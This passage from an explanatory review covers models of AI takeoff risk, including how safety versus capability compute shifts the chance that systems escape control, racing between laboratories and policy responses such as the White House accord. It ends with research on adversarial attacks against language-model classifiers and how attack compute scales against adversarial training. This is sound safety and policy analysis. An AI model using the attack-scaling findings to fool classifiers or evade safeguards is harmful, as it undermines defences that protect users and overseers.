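which happens at month 22.1. Halving capability research therefore costs only 4.1 months, because chips are more plentiful by the time the slowed laboratory reaches the later stages. If compute weren't growing, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)),

where s is safety's share of compute and σ is 0.086 a month. Half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no compute of its own, and might come from studying how released models behave. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share doubles it.

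Knowledge lowers the hazard, λ, through the last factor in

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S).

With safety at 5 percent of compute, this factor halves about every eight months. Gan calls h(F) state risk, the danger that a system of capability F might escape control during another month of use. Step risk, k(F), is the danger of each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Slower research adds months of state risk without adding step risk, and it allows more time to build up knowledge that reduces both.

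Summing the hazard over the takeoff period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The scenario's 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan assumes that half of this is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range. At full speed, the laboratory crosses the second half of that range in about the last three months.

### What a larger safety share achieves

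Suppose a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so customers' share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. Moving that compute to safety research raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent and leaves capability research at 50 percent.

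Learning speeds up by the factor

0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8 / 5) = 1.36,

or 36 percent, and knowledge now halves the hazard every six months or so. H falls from 1.39 to 0.86, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Returns diminish along the way. At 14.8 percent, another percentage point adds only about 60 percent as much knowledge as the first extra point did.

The size of the benefit depends on σ, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value at which a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a system of continuing risk assessments, and Gan applied it to an initial pause. The chosen value implies that a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two thirds of all later danger. InstructGPT and Anthropic's automated researchers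 provide no evidence of an effect that large on catastrophic risk.

If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk at full speed would be 97.9 percent. A safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it to 96.8 percent, a reduction of about one percentage point instead of 17. If we make a smaller change and assume that the initial pause would have lowered the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, the 14.8 percent share leaves a risk of 62.9 percent.

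The starting probability has less effect on the proportional reduction in risk. The same policy lowers a 25 percent risk to 16.3 percent and a 5 percent risk to 3.1 percent.

The model also assumes that danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because an advanced system that is still under control helps to align its successors. Gan tests a case in which state risk continues at its final level and fades only as knowledge grows. The probability is then 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with the larger safety share. If danger does outlast the takeoff period, the policy would therefore help far less than the headline figures suggest.

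Gan is the only author and takes responsibility for the results, but used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. Separate numerical methods closely reproduce the calculations, which makes an arithmetic mistake less likely but isn't evidence for the assumed hazard or the fitted value of σ.

### Early and late spending

The same sacrifice by customers improves safety more if it comes early. In one of Gan's plans, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until capability has covered 30 percent of its range, and 5 percent after that, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 52.1 percent. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety, returns to 5 percent at the halfway point, and lowers the probability to 51 percent.

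"Early" here refers to capability rather than time. At full speed, the first 30 percent of the capability range takes about 12 of the 18 months, and the first half takes about 15. The extra spending therefore lasts for most of the takeoff period and stops shortly before the most dangerous stretch, when new knowledge would have little time left to help.

Moving compute into safety research early takes little from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. The knowledge gained also protects against all the danger still to come. But part of the advantage of moving early comes from the model's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Compute grows eightfold in 18 months, yet researchers learn as much in a month from 10 percent of the small initial stock as from 10 percent of the final one. If the part of learning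 that uses compute grew with the square root of the amount, that part of the advantage would disappear, although early knowledge would still protect for longer.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when an extra month is worth more because danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. The group objects to fixed compute shares partly because most of the extra time these provide comes while capability is still low. Its view differs from Gan's partly because Gan's plan moves compute into safety without slowing capability at all, whereas the AI Futures Project is discussing when to slow it. But when Gan also allows cuts to capability research, the best plans usually make them near the start, because an early delay gives researchers more time to learn before every later stage.

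The disagreement is partly about how much better AI will make safety research. Gan's main case keeps σ constant. The best plan would shift safety compute towards the end of the takeoff period, relative to the compute customers get, only if σ rose more than 3.16-fold over that period, and even that might not be enough. Anthropic's agents worked quickly on faults with good tests, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed at open-ended questions. A rise that large is therefore possible for some safety work and doubtful for the rest.

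Time can matter as much as compute. Gan also runs the model with a takeoff period of 36 months, adjusting it so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. Early spending, with the same percentage loss to customers, then lowers the risk to 25.4 percent instead of 51 percent.

### Customers or capability research

Once safety has 14.8 percent of compute, the next percentage point can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers delays no capabilities, while taking it from research ends the takeoff period 0.11 months, or about three days, later. The delay gives knowledge more time to grow but slightly lengthens exposure to state risk. On balance, taking the point from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

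Customers also lose from the delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once it reaches the endpoint. Gan considers a "full redeployment" case, in which customers can use all of those chips at once and their share jumps to 95 percent, and a "no redeployment" case, in which they can use none of them and their share stays at 45 percent. The table converts Gan's figures into percentage points of catastrophe probability and percentages of the services delivered during the takeoff period.

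| Source of one more point of compute for safety | Fall in probability | Services lost, full redeployment | Services lost, no redeployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Capability research | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 1.2% |

For every 1 percent of services lost, taking compute from customers lowers the probability by about 1.1 points. Taking it from capability research lowers it by about 0.8 points if customers can use all the freed chips (full redeployment) and 1.5 points if they can use none (no redeployment). Taking compute from customers therefore sacrifices fewer services for the same reduction under full redeployment, but more under no redeployment.

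The two are equally cheap when customers get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Gan calls this the funding threshold. Finishing then multiplies the value of their services by

√(63.5 / 35.2) = 1.34.

If a larger share of compute is redeployed, each month of delay holds back a bigger improvement in services, so taking compute from them now causes a smaller net loss. Full redeployment would raise the value of services at the finish by 64 percent, compared with 13 percent without redeployment.

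Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic can move its chips between uses today, but it warns in its share registration that leased infrastructure may not suit its future needs. Customers could be the cheaper source even if the chips were not redeployed immediately. If the freed chips reached customers gradually over 6 to 24 months, an earlier finish would bring the whole expansion forward, and they would lose even more from a delay.

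At an 11.5 percent sacrifice, the source of the compute has little effect on total risk if the spending comes early. Allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by a further 0.9 points under no redeployment and by almost nothing under full redeployment. The source matters more for larger sacrifices, as these probabilities of catastrophe under full redeployment show.

| Services customers give up | Customers pay, constant shares | Customers pay, early spending | Early spending, research cuts allowed |
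|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

As customers' share shrinks, each further point taken from them does more harm, while the harm from taking a point from capability research doesn't grow in the same way. Above a sacrifice of about 30 percent, taking compute from research does less harm, even under full redeployment. A regulator could therefore achieve a modest improvement without touching capability research, but would have to draw on it to bring the risk near 20 percent.

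### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on how much of the laboratory's compute capability research already uses. Taking one percentage point from a 65 percent share is a smaller proportional cut than taking it from a 50 percent share, so it causes less delay. At a 65 percent share, the threshold rises to 97.4 percent, which is more than customers could receive even under full redeployment. At the 11.5 percent sacrifice, capability research is always the better source of compute once its share exceeds about 64 percent. Below about 42 percent, customers are the better source even if they can use none of the freed chips.

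Real laboratories are close enough to these limits that the answer can change from year to year. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share in early 2026 could have been above or below 64 percent, as noted earlier.

How strongly capability research responds to compute has a similar effect. The model sets this response with an exponent of 0.5 in the capability equation. In either redeployment case, the compute for safety should come from capability research if the exponent is below 0.31, because cutting that research would then cause so little delay, and from compute serving customers if it is above 0.85.

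Slowing research also looks better when extra safety compute adds little to learning. Learning that needs no compute continues during a delay, while buying more compute adds only to the rest. If three quarters of learning needed no compute, instead of half, the threshold would rise from 63.5 to 75.2 percent. If nine tenths needed none, it would be 116 percent, and a threshold above 100 means that slowing research is cheaper no matter how much customers can use. Sharply diminishing returns also raise the threshold, to 95 percent when an exponent of 0.2 replaces the square root in the learning equation.

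The threshold depends most on how customer services are valued. With an exponent of 0.25 in place of the square root, customers lose much more from each further cut, and the threshold rises to about 240 percent. With an exponent of 0.75, it falls to 42.9 percent. The choice of exponent is a judgment about how to value services, and nothing in the model determines which exponent is right.

The limited evidence available goes against the main case. If prices reflect the value of the last unit used, the square root implies that a 1 percent fall in price would raise the use of AI by 2 percent. Gan cites short-run estimates of little more than 1 percent, which imply an exponent near zero. Taking compute from capability research would then sacrifice much less than taking it from customers. The estimates weaken the case for taking compute from customers, but they don't settle the matter, because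 customers may respond more strongly over several years.

### Spillover into capability

The results above assume that safety compute does not advance capability. Gan also tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. The effect on risk is small when the shares are held fixed. With safety's share at 14.5 percent, the probability of catastrophe rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

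The larger effect is on how much customers sacrifice. They get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the compute they lost. A regulator who didn't know this would have to choose a split that kept within the permitted sacrifice without spillover, and so would move less compute into safety than the limit allowed. Under full redeployment and an 11.5 percent sacrifice, the risk this regulator could have avoided is 5.4 points if learning works as in the main case, and 5.9 points if safety research also benefits from the laboratory's growing stock of chips.

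By comparison, not knowing σ does almost no harm in the cases Gan tests without spillover, because nearly the same split is best whether safety research is productive or not. But Gan fixes the sacrifice in advance and asks only how to use it. A funder deciding whether safety deserves an 11.5 percent sacrifice at all would need to know whether the research is productive enough to reduce risk by 17 points or only one.

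The AI Futures Project assumes the same rate of spillover in its proposal, which gives 25 percent of compute to safety and 5 percent to capability research. The safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. Putting these shares into Gan's capability equation gives a finish at about month 28, ten months late. Without spillover, the finish would come at about month 33, a fifteen-month delay that exceeds the year the group thinks China would need to catch up. Spillover would therefore make a rival less likely to catch up, but it would also give safety researchers less time. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, which would be harmless even if companies spent it all on capability, and raising the minimum once the rules work.

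### When moving compute to safety raises risk

Moving compute from capability research to safety raises the chance of catastrophe if researchers learn nothing and danger accrues with time, because the laboratory then spends longer at each dangerous level. Suppose, for example, that the hazard is a constant 2 percent a month. Over 18 months, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30 percent. If halving capability research stretches the period to 22.1 months, the chance rises to 36 percent.

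If all the danger were step risk, the delay would not add any risk, because the laboratory would still take the same steps. Any learning during the delay would lower the risk. A complete pause differs from a permanent cut in research. If chips continue to accumulate during the pause, the laboratory moves through the dangerous levels faster afterwards, so state risk can fall even if nobody learns anything.

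Between these extremes, at a tenth of the fitted productivity, safety compute lowers the hazard whichever source it comes from. It lowers the hazard more when it is taken from customers, because delay adds more risk through longer exposure than it removes through extra learning time. Delay by itself begins to lower the hazard at about 16 percent of the fitted productivity.

The AI Futures Project's monthly risk limit also requires a minimum rate of learning. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that a regulator can promise both a limit on hazard and a completion date for development only by ruling out very low safety productivity. Under the limit, the laboratory must gain a certain amount of knowledge before it may continue, so if it learns too slowly, the regulator must give up either the limit or the deadline.

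### Growth as a source of safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the argument about exposure to technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. Total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the total. Stopping is dangerous in this model because a society that stayed at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would have a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

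Their second model lets society reduce the hazard by using less of what technology allows. Consumption is Ax, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of its potential that society uses. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than α. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and x stays the same. If society halves x when technology doubles, consumption stays the same and the hazard falls to half its original level.

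A richer society gains less from more consumption and has more to lose, so it chooses more safety. The hazard may rise at first and later fall, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, most safety spending comes late, when society can best afford it, while Gan's model puts it early. Gan's regulator values an extra unit of services equally in every month, however much customers already have, so it doesn't become more willing to give up services for safety as wealth grows. The danger in Gan's model also ends with the takeoff period, so safety knowledge has less time to reduce risk as the end approaches. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no such end date, and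 society can lower its risk for as long as it exists. Their reasoning suits gradual growth over generations better than it suits a laboratory with 18 months left.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limit their result to accelerations that speed up all technology equally. They give a counterexample in which protection improves with calendar time and the hazard is A / (1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

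Gan's model resembles this counterexample because, at the usual safety share, half of the learning happens at a fixed monthly rate however fast capability advances. A laboratory that speeds up capability research therefore reaches each dangerous level having learned less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse balanced acceleration, so their case for faster growth doesn't extend to extra money for AI capability alone without evidence that safety would keep pace.

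## Three competing laboratories and the incentive to favour capability

In Gan's model of safety compute, a regulator decides how one laboratory divides its chips, but real laboratories make that choice themselves while competing with close rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing laboratories into the same takeoff scenario. Each has good reason to keep spending on capability, even though all three would be better off if they all went more slowly.

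The idea goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that the value of arriving first can lead developers to skimp on safety. In their model, each team makes a single decision. Later models add factors that a funder or regulator might change, such as the price of compute or how much companies can see of one another's progress.

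### What a month's lead is worth

Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses how much of its compute to give to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. If no catastrophe happens, each laboratory ends the takeoff period with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B, which represents commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all three own.

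Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55 percent of the time. Laboratories also discount the future by 3 percent a year, so they would prefer to finish sooner even without a prize.

Suppose all three laboratories give half their compute to capability research, and one considers finishing a month earlier. Doing so would raise its chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent. Its expected payoff was 2B (the business plus a third of the prize), so the better chance adds about 2.5 percent, and finishing sooner adds another 0.25 percent. But faster research also makes a catastrophe more likely, which lowers the expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. The gain and the loss cancel, so the laboratory has no reason to change its speed.

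The extra danger also lowers each rival's payoff by 2.75 percent, and together the rivals lose the 2.5 percent that the first laboratory gained in prize money. A month that leaves the first laboratory no worse off therefore lowers the group's total payoff by about 8 percent of one laboratory's payoff. Gan doesn't count harm to the public, or what customers gain from getting better AI sooner.

If one of the three laboratories pays for safety research that makes everyone's payoff 3 percent safer, it receives only a third of the benefit. If it pays for capability research instead, it keeps the full benefit of its improved chance of winning the prize, although the group gains nothing from a change of winner. A laboratory can therefore earn more from capability research even when safety research would benefit the group more.

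### Racing and a common rule

Gan compares two cases. In the first, the three laboratories race. In the second, a common rule sets the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. The cases differ because racing laboratories compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two, which is the hazard externality.

| Forces at work | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
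|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The first row is an assumption. It repeats the full-speed case of the earlier model, and Gan sets the value of a lead so that racing laboratories behave that way. The other rows are results, except for the 37-month figure, which comes from putting the 3.1 percent share into Gan's capability equation.

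After 69 months, a research share of 0.06 percent is still more compute than the laboratory's entire stock at the start, because compute in the model doubles every six months and has by then grown about 2,900-fold. The result depends on that growth continuing for almost six years.

If a lottery awarded the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already counted the danger to one another, the same lottery would lower the probability from 33 to 5.8 percent, closing only 39 percent of that gap. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, the lottery closes 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as though the prize were three times as large.

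Gan also recalibrates the model to a 25 percent probability at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent, so the hazard externality is slightly more important than the contest. If the full-speed probability is below about 12 percent, laboratories would give more than half their compute to capability research even without a prize, because the danger they take into account is too small to outweigh their impatience. The 5 and 10 percent medians in the survey that Jones cites both fall in this range.

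### Safety compute compared with slower research

Gan finds that if laboratories had to meet the AI Futures Project's 25 percent minimum for safety research but could still race, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Because each advance would be less dangerous, the laboratories would speed up and put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers.

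The table compares this with slower research. Gan gives all the figures except 46 and 16 percent, which come from putting the stated shares into the model's equations.

| Capability research | 5% safety share | 25% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 53.6% |
| Held at 50% of compute | 75% | about 46% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 47% | about 16% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 5.8% | 4.1% |

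A year's delay and a fivefold increase in safety compute have about the same effect on their own, provided the laboratories don't respond to the larger safety share by speeding up. Together they have a much larger effect, because safety knowledge grows faster and has longer to grow. With no deadline, the larger safety share makes little difference, since most of the knowledge accumulates over the years of waiting anyway.

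Waiting is so productive because Gan keeps the earlier model's assumptions about learning, including the untested value for the productivity of safety research. If researchers learned nothing, the laboratories would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

The 53.6 percent also depends on the laboratories' payoff, which leaves out income from customers. Anthropic's revenue is several times what it spends on serving customers, so it would be unlikely to stop serving them to win a race. If laboratories kept some compute for customers, they would have less to speed up with, and the probability would be between 46 and 53.6 percent.

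Better safety research prompts a similar response. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the probability would fall to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same speed. But racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability would be 66 percent instead. Automated safety researchers could have this effect if they worked as well as their developers hope.

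### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Gan fixes the safety share, so the laboratories can't cut safety to go faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total budget is spread over more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

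Catastrophe also becomes more likely with more competitors in Gan's model. When the number of laboratories rises from two to four, the share of compute they give to capability research rises from 11 to 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 81 percent. Gan gives each new laboratory its own compute, so the two models produce similar results under different assumptions about resources.

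Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race.

For example, suppose a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion and the prize is worth $120 billion. If one firm stays out of the race while its two rivals compete, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, so the firm expects to lose $50 billion. If it joins, the chance rises to 55 percent, but it also has a 15 percent chance of winning the prize without a catastrophe. Its expected loss is $55 billion minus $18 billion, or $37 billion. The firm does better by joining, although all three would prefer that nobody raced.

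Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical number, laboratories can spend extra money on safety as well as speed, but above it, extra money makes the race more dangerous. Limits on compute could therefore make the race less safe in a concentrated industry.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reach a similar result for the price of compute. Each laboratory buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. Leaving out constant factors,

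p = X(p)^β and s = X(s)^α / p^θ.

Here X(p) and X(s) are the amounts of compute for each purpose, and β and α measure how well that compute works. The last term, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and compute becomes cheap enough that a laboratory buys four times as much for both safety and performance, which doubles its performance. The extra safety compute alone would double s, but if θ is 2, the better performance divides s by four, so the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half. Among identical laboratories, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller.

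Subsidies to a single laboratory are harder to judge. A modest subsidy can intensify the race, but a very large one makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured laboratory can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that laboratories want better performance only to win. If they also value having advanced AI sooner, even an unchallenged leader has a reason to hurry.

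Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a laboratory that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its competitors often makes disaster more likely. The subsidy works better when the competitors think safety is trivially easy, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster. These results come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so they aren't general proofs. Funders still have reason to be careful about offering unconditional discounts on compute to the developer that looks most responsible. The researchers suggest studying contracts that offer the discount in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety.

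### Slowing down without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about voluntary restraint. They study two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and both firms then risk losing all their future profits. "Pacing" means catching up with the safety level and then advancing no faster than it does.

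Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both run at top speed, and safety advances at 40 percent of that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 4 percent a year, which is 6 percentage points less. They still do better pacing together than racing together if getting ahead of safety brings a constant hazard above 6 percent a year. But a firm that breaks away also takes profit from its rival, which gives it a further reason to race that this calculation leaves out.

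When the hazard is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. When the hazard is high, pacing can be stable but racing can't. Between these levels, either is possible, and which one happens can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms that tie their speed to safety progress can then move faster. In Gan's model, laboratories only weigh the remaining danger against the prize, so more productive safety research leads them to speed up and lose part of the benefit. How much a funder gains from safety research therefore depends partly on how firms choose their speed.

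Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Jensen and colleagues report an exception to the case for openness. Revealing capabilities may not reduce risk when the race is intensely competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every laboratory publishes its capability research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research advances the whole industry, so each weighs the full danger and slows to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would delay publication or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they did publish.

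Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less in Gan's model. If one cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two lower theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Most of the improvement comes from removing the first laboratory's own third of the danger. With a smaller prize, rivals could even respond to modest restraint by speeding up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, a credible commitment to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too.

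### Customers, liability and rivals abroad

Laboratories have some reasons to invest in safety that these models omit or underweight. Customers may pay for it, as they did with InstructGPT. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ, citing self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe as well as capable. A good reputation can have the same effect. But customers reward the kinds of safety they can notice, and a small chance of a catastrophe that affects everyone is hard to notice in a product.

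Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense, but that a strong first-mover advantage can still cause a race to the bottom.

Liability could make laboratories pay for the danger they create. If each had to account for the full danger it poses to the other two, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent, the figure in the "contest only" row of Gan's first table. Charging them for harm to the public as well would slow them further. But a company destroyed by a catastrophe can't pay damages, so the charge would have to come beforehand, perhaps through insurance premiums, which would require measuring the risk well enough to set a price.

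The most politically influential objection is that American restraint would help China. Fortune (2026) reports that Donald Trump cancelled a signing event for an AI order in May 2026 because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. An international agreement might solve this problem, but Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which quotes him, disputes the idea that countries are trapped in an arms race.

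When a foreign rival is close behind, taking safety compute from customers becomes more attractive relative to slowing research, because it doesn't delay the end of the takeoff period. Gan's common rule delays it by 51 months, far longer than the year or so that China might need to catch up. The version with a 12-month limit is therefore more realistic, and with the usual 5 percent safety share it leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

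### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on speed, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. That fits Gan's finding that a laboratory gains little safety by slowing down alone.

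Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies supported Amodei's call, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical explanation of why companies ask to be regulated, which is that common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both motives can be present, and the models can't show which is stronger.

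On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

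Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories do more or better safety research. But the accord doesn't require any particular safety share, and in the model, even raising that share from 5 to 25 percent leaves the probability of catastrophe at 53.6 percent.

Gan's model leaves out the direct effects of monitoring, such as finding a dangerous fault before a company releases a system. Fudenberg and Koh identify hidden capabilities as an obstacle to pacing, so audits that revealed them might also help rivals trust one another. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

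The signatories say it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. That would make the audits compulsory but leave each company free to choose its speed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could try to agree on a slower pace at those meetings, but Gan points out that even setting standards together may raise antitrust concerns.

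## Attack and defence compute in tests of model robustness

The models of competition between laboratories treat danger as a general hazard that safety research lowers. When the danger comes from deliberate misuse of a language model, researchers can directly measure how much harder an attack becomes when the developer spends more on defence. In 2024 tests on small models, the compute needed for an attack grew more slowly than the compute used for defence. Since then, attacks on a few well-protected commercial models have become much harder, and at Anthropic, where figures for the resources used are public, better design contributed more to this than extra compute.

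### Attacks on small classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of them classified text into one of two categories, such as spam or ordinary email. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify a text that it had previously got right.

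The researchers varied attack compute by changing how long a program could search for an input that fooled the model. They varied defence compute by changing the number of rounds of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks. Each round added 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on 1,000 texts, some altered by an attacker and some not. The largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60.

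Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one about fifty times smaller. Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and more rounds brought it below 5 percent.

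Extra attack compute also worked smoothly, against models with and without this training. If p is the attack's success rate and κ the compute behind it, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = c × κ^a,

where c and a are constants for a given model and task. If a is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success, so a 2 percent success rate becomes about 4 percent and a 50 percent rate becomes 67 percent. On this curve, attacks never become impossible, only more expensive. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on these experiments, explains that larger models tend to have a shallower curve, so attackers need more extra compute for the same improvement.

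### The slope

Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender used 1 percent more compute, the compute the attacker needed rose by less than 1 percent. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker therefore succeeded more often.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. The compute the attacker needs then grows as the square root of the defender's compute. If the attacker needs 10 units when the defender uses 100, quadrupling defence to 400 only doubles the attacker's requirement to 20. Quadrupling defence again, to 1,600, raises the requirement to 40. The first 300 extra units of defence therefore add 10 units to the attacker's requirement, or about 0.03 per unit of defence. The next 1,200 add 20, or about 0.02 per unit.

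These ratios count the compute used to attack one text, whereas the defender trains the model once for all texts. If the attacker had to repeat the work on 1,000 texts, the first 300 units of defence would add 10,000 units to the compute they need, and the ratio would be 33. If a single attack worked on every text, the ratio would stay at 0.03. A slope below 1 shows that each further unit of defence adds less to the attacker's compute than the one before, but it doesn't show which side gets more from a unit of compute.

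In the spam results, an attacker who used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each text succeeded about half the time before adversarial training, so each success took about two millionths. The defender then used ten millionths on adversarial training. The same attack now succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, so each success took more than ten millionths. If the attacker kept using a millionth per text, the extra compute needed for two successes would exceed what the defender used on adversarial training.

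The slopes describe a model of fixed size, but Howe and colleagues also found that larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. Suppose a small model takes 100 units of compute to train against attacks and 10 to attack, while a larger one takes 1,000 and 300. Extra training on either model may have a slope of 0.5, but moving from the small model to the large one multiplies the defender's compute by 10 and the attacker's by 30. This is why the researchers conclude that attackers have the advantage at every size they tested, but that defenders could gain it in the long run if the trend continues.

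The defender's compute in this comparison excludes pretraining the larger model. A developer may be building that model anyway, in which case the added robustness is a spillover from capability investment. But a more capable model is also more useful to an attacker.

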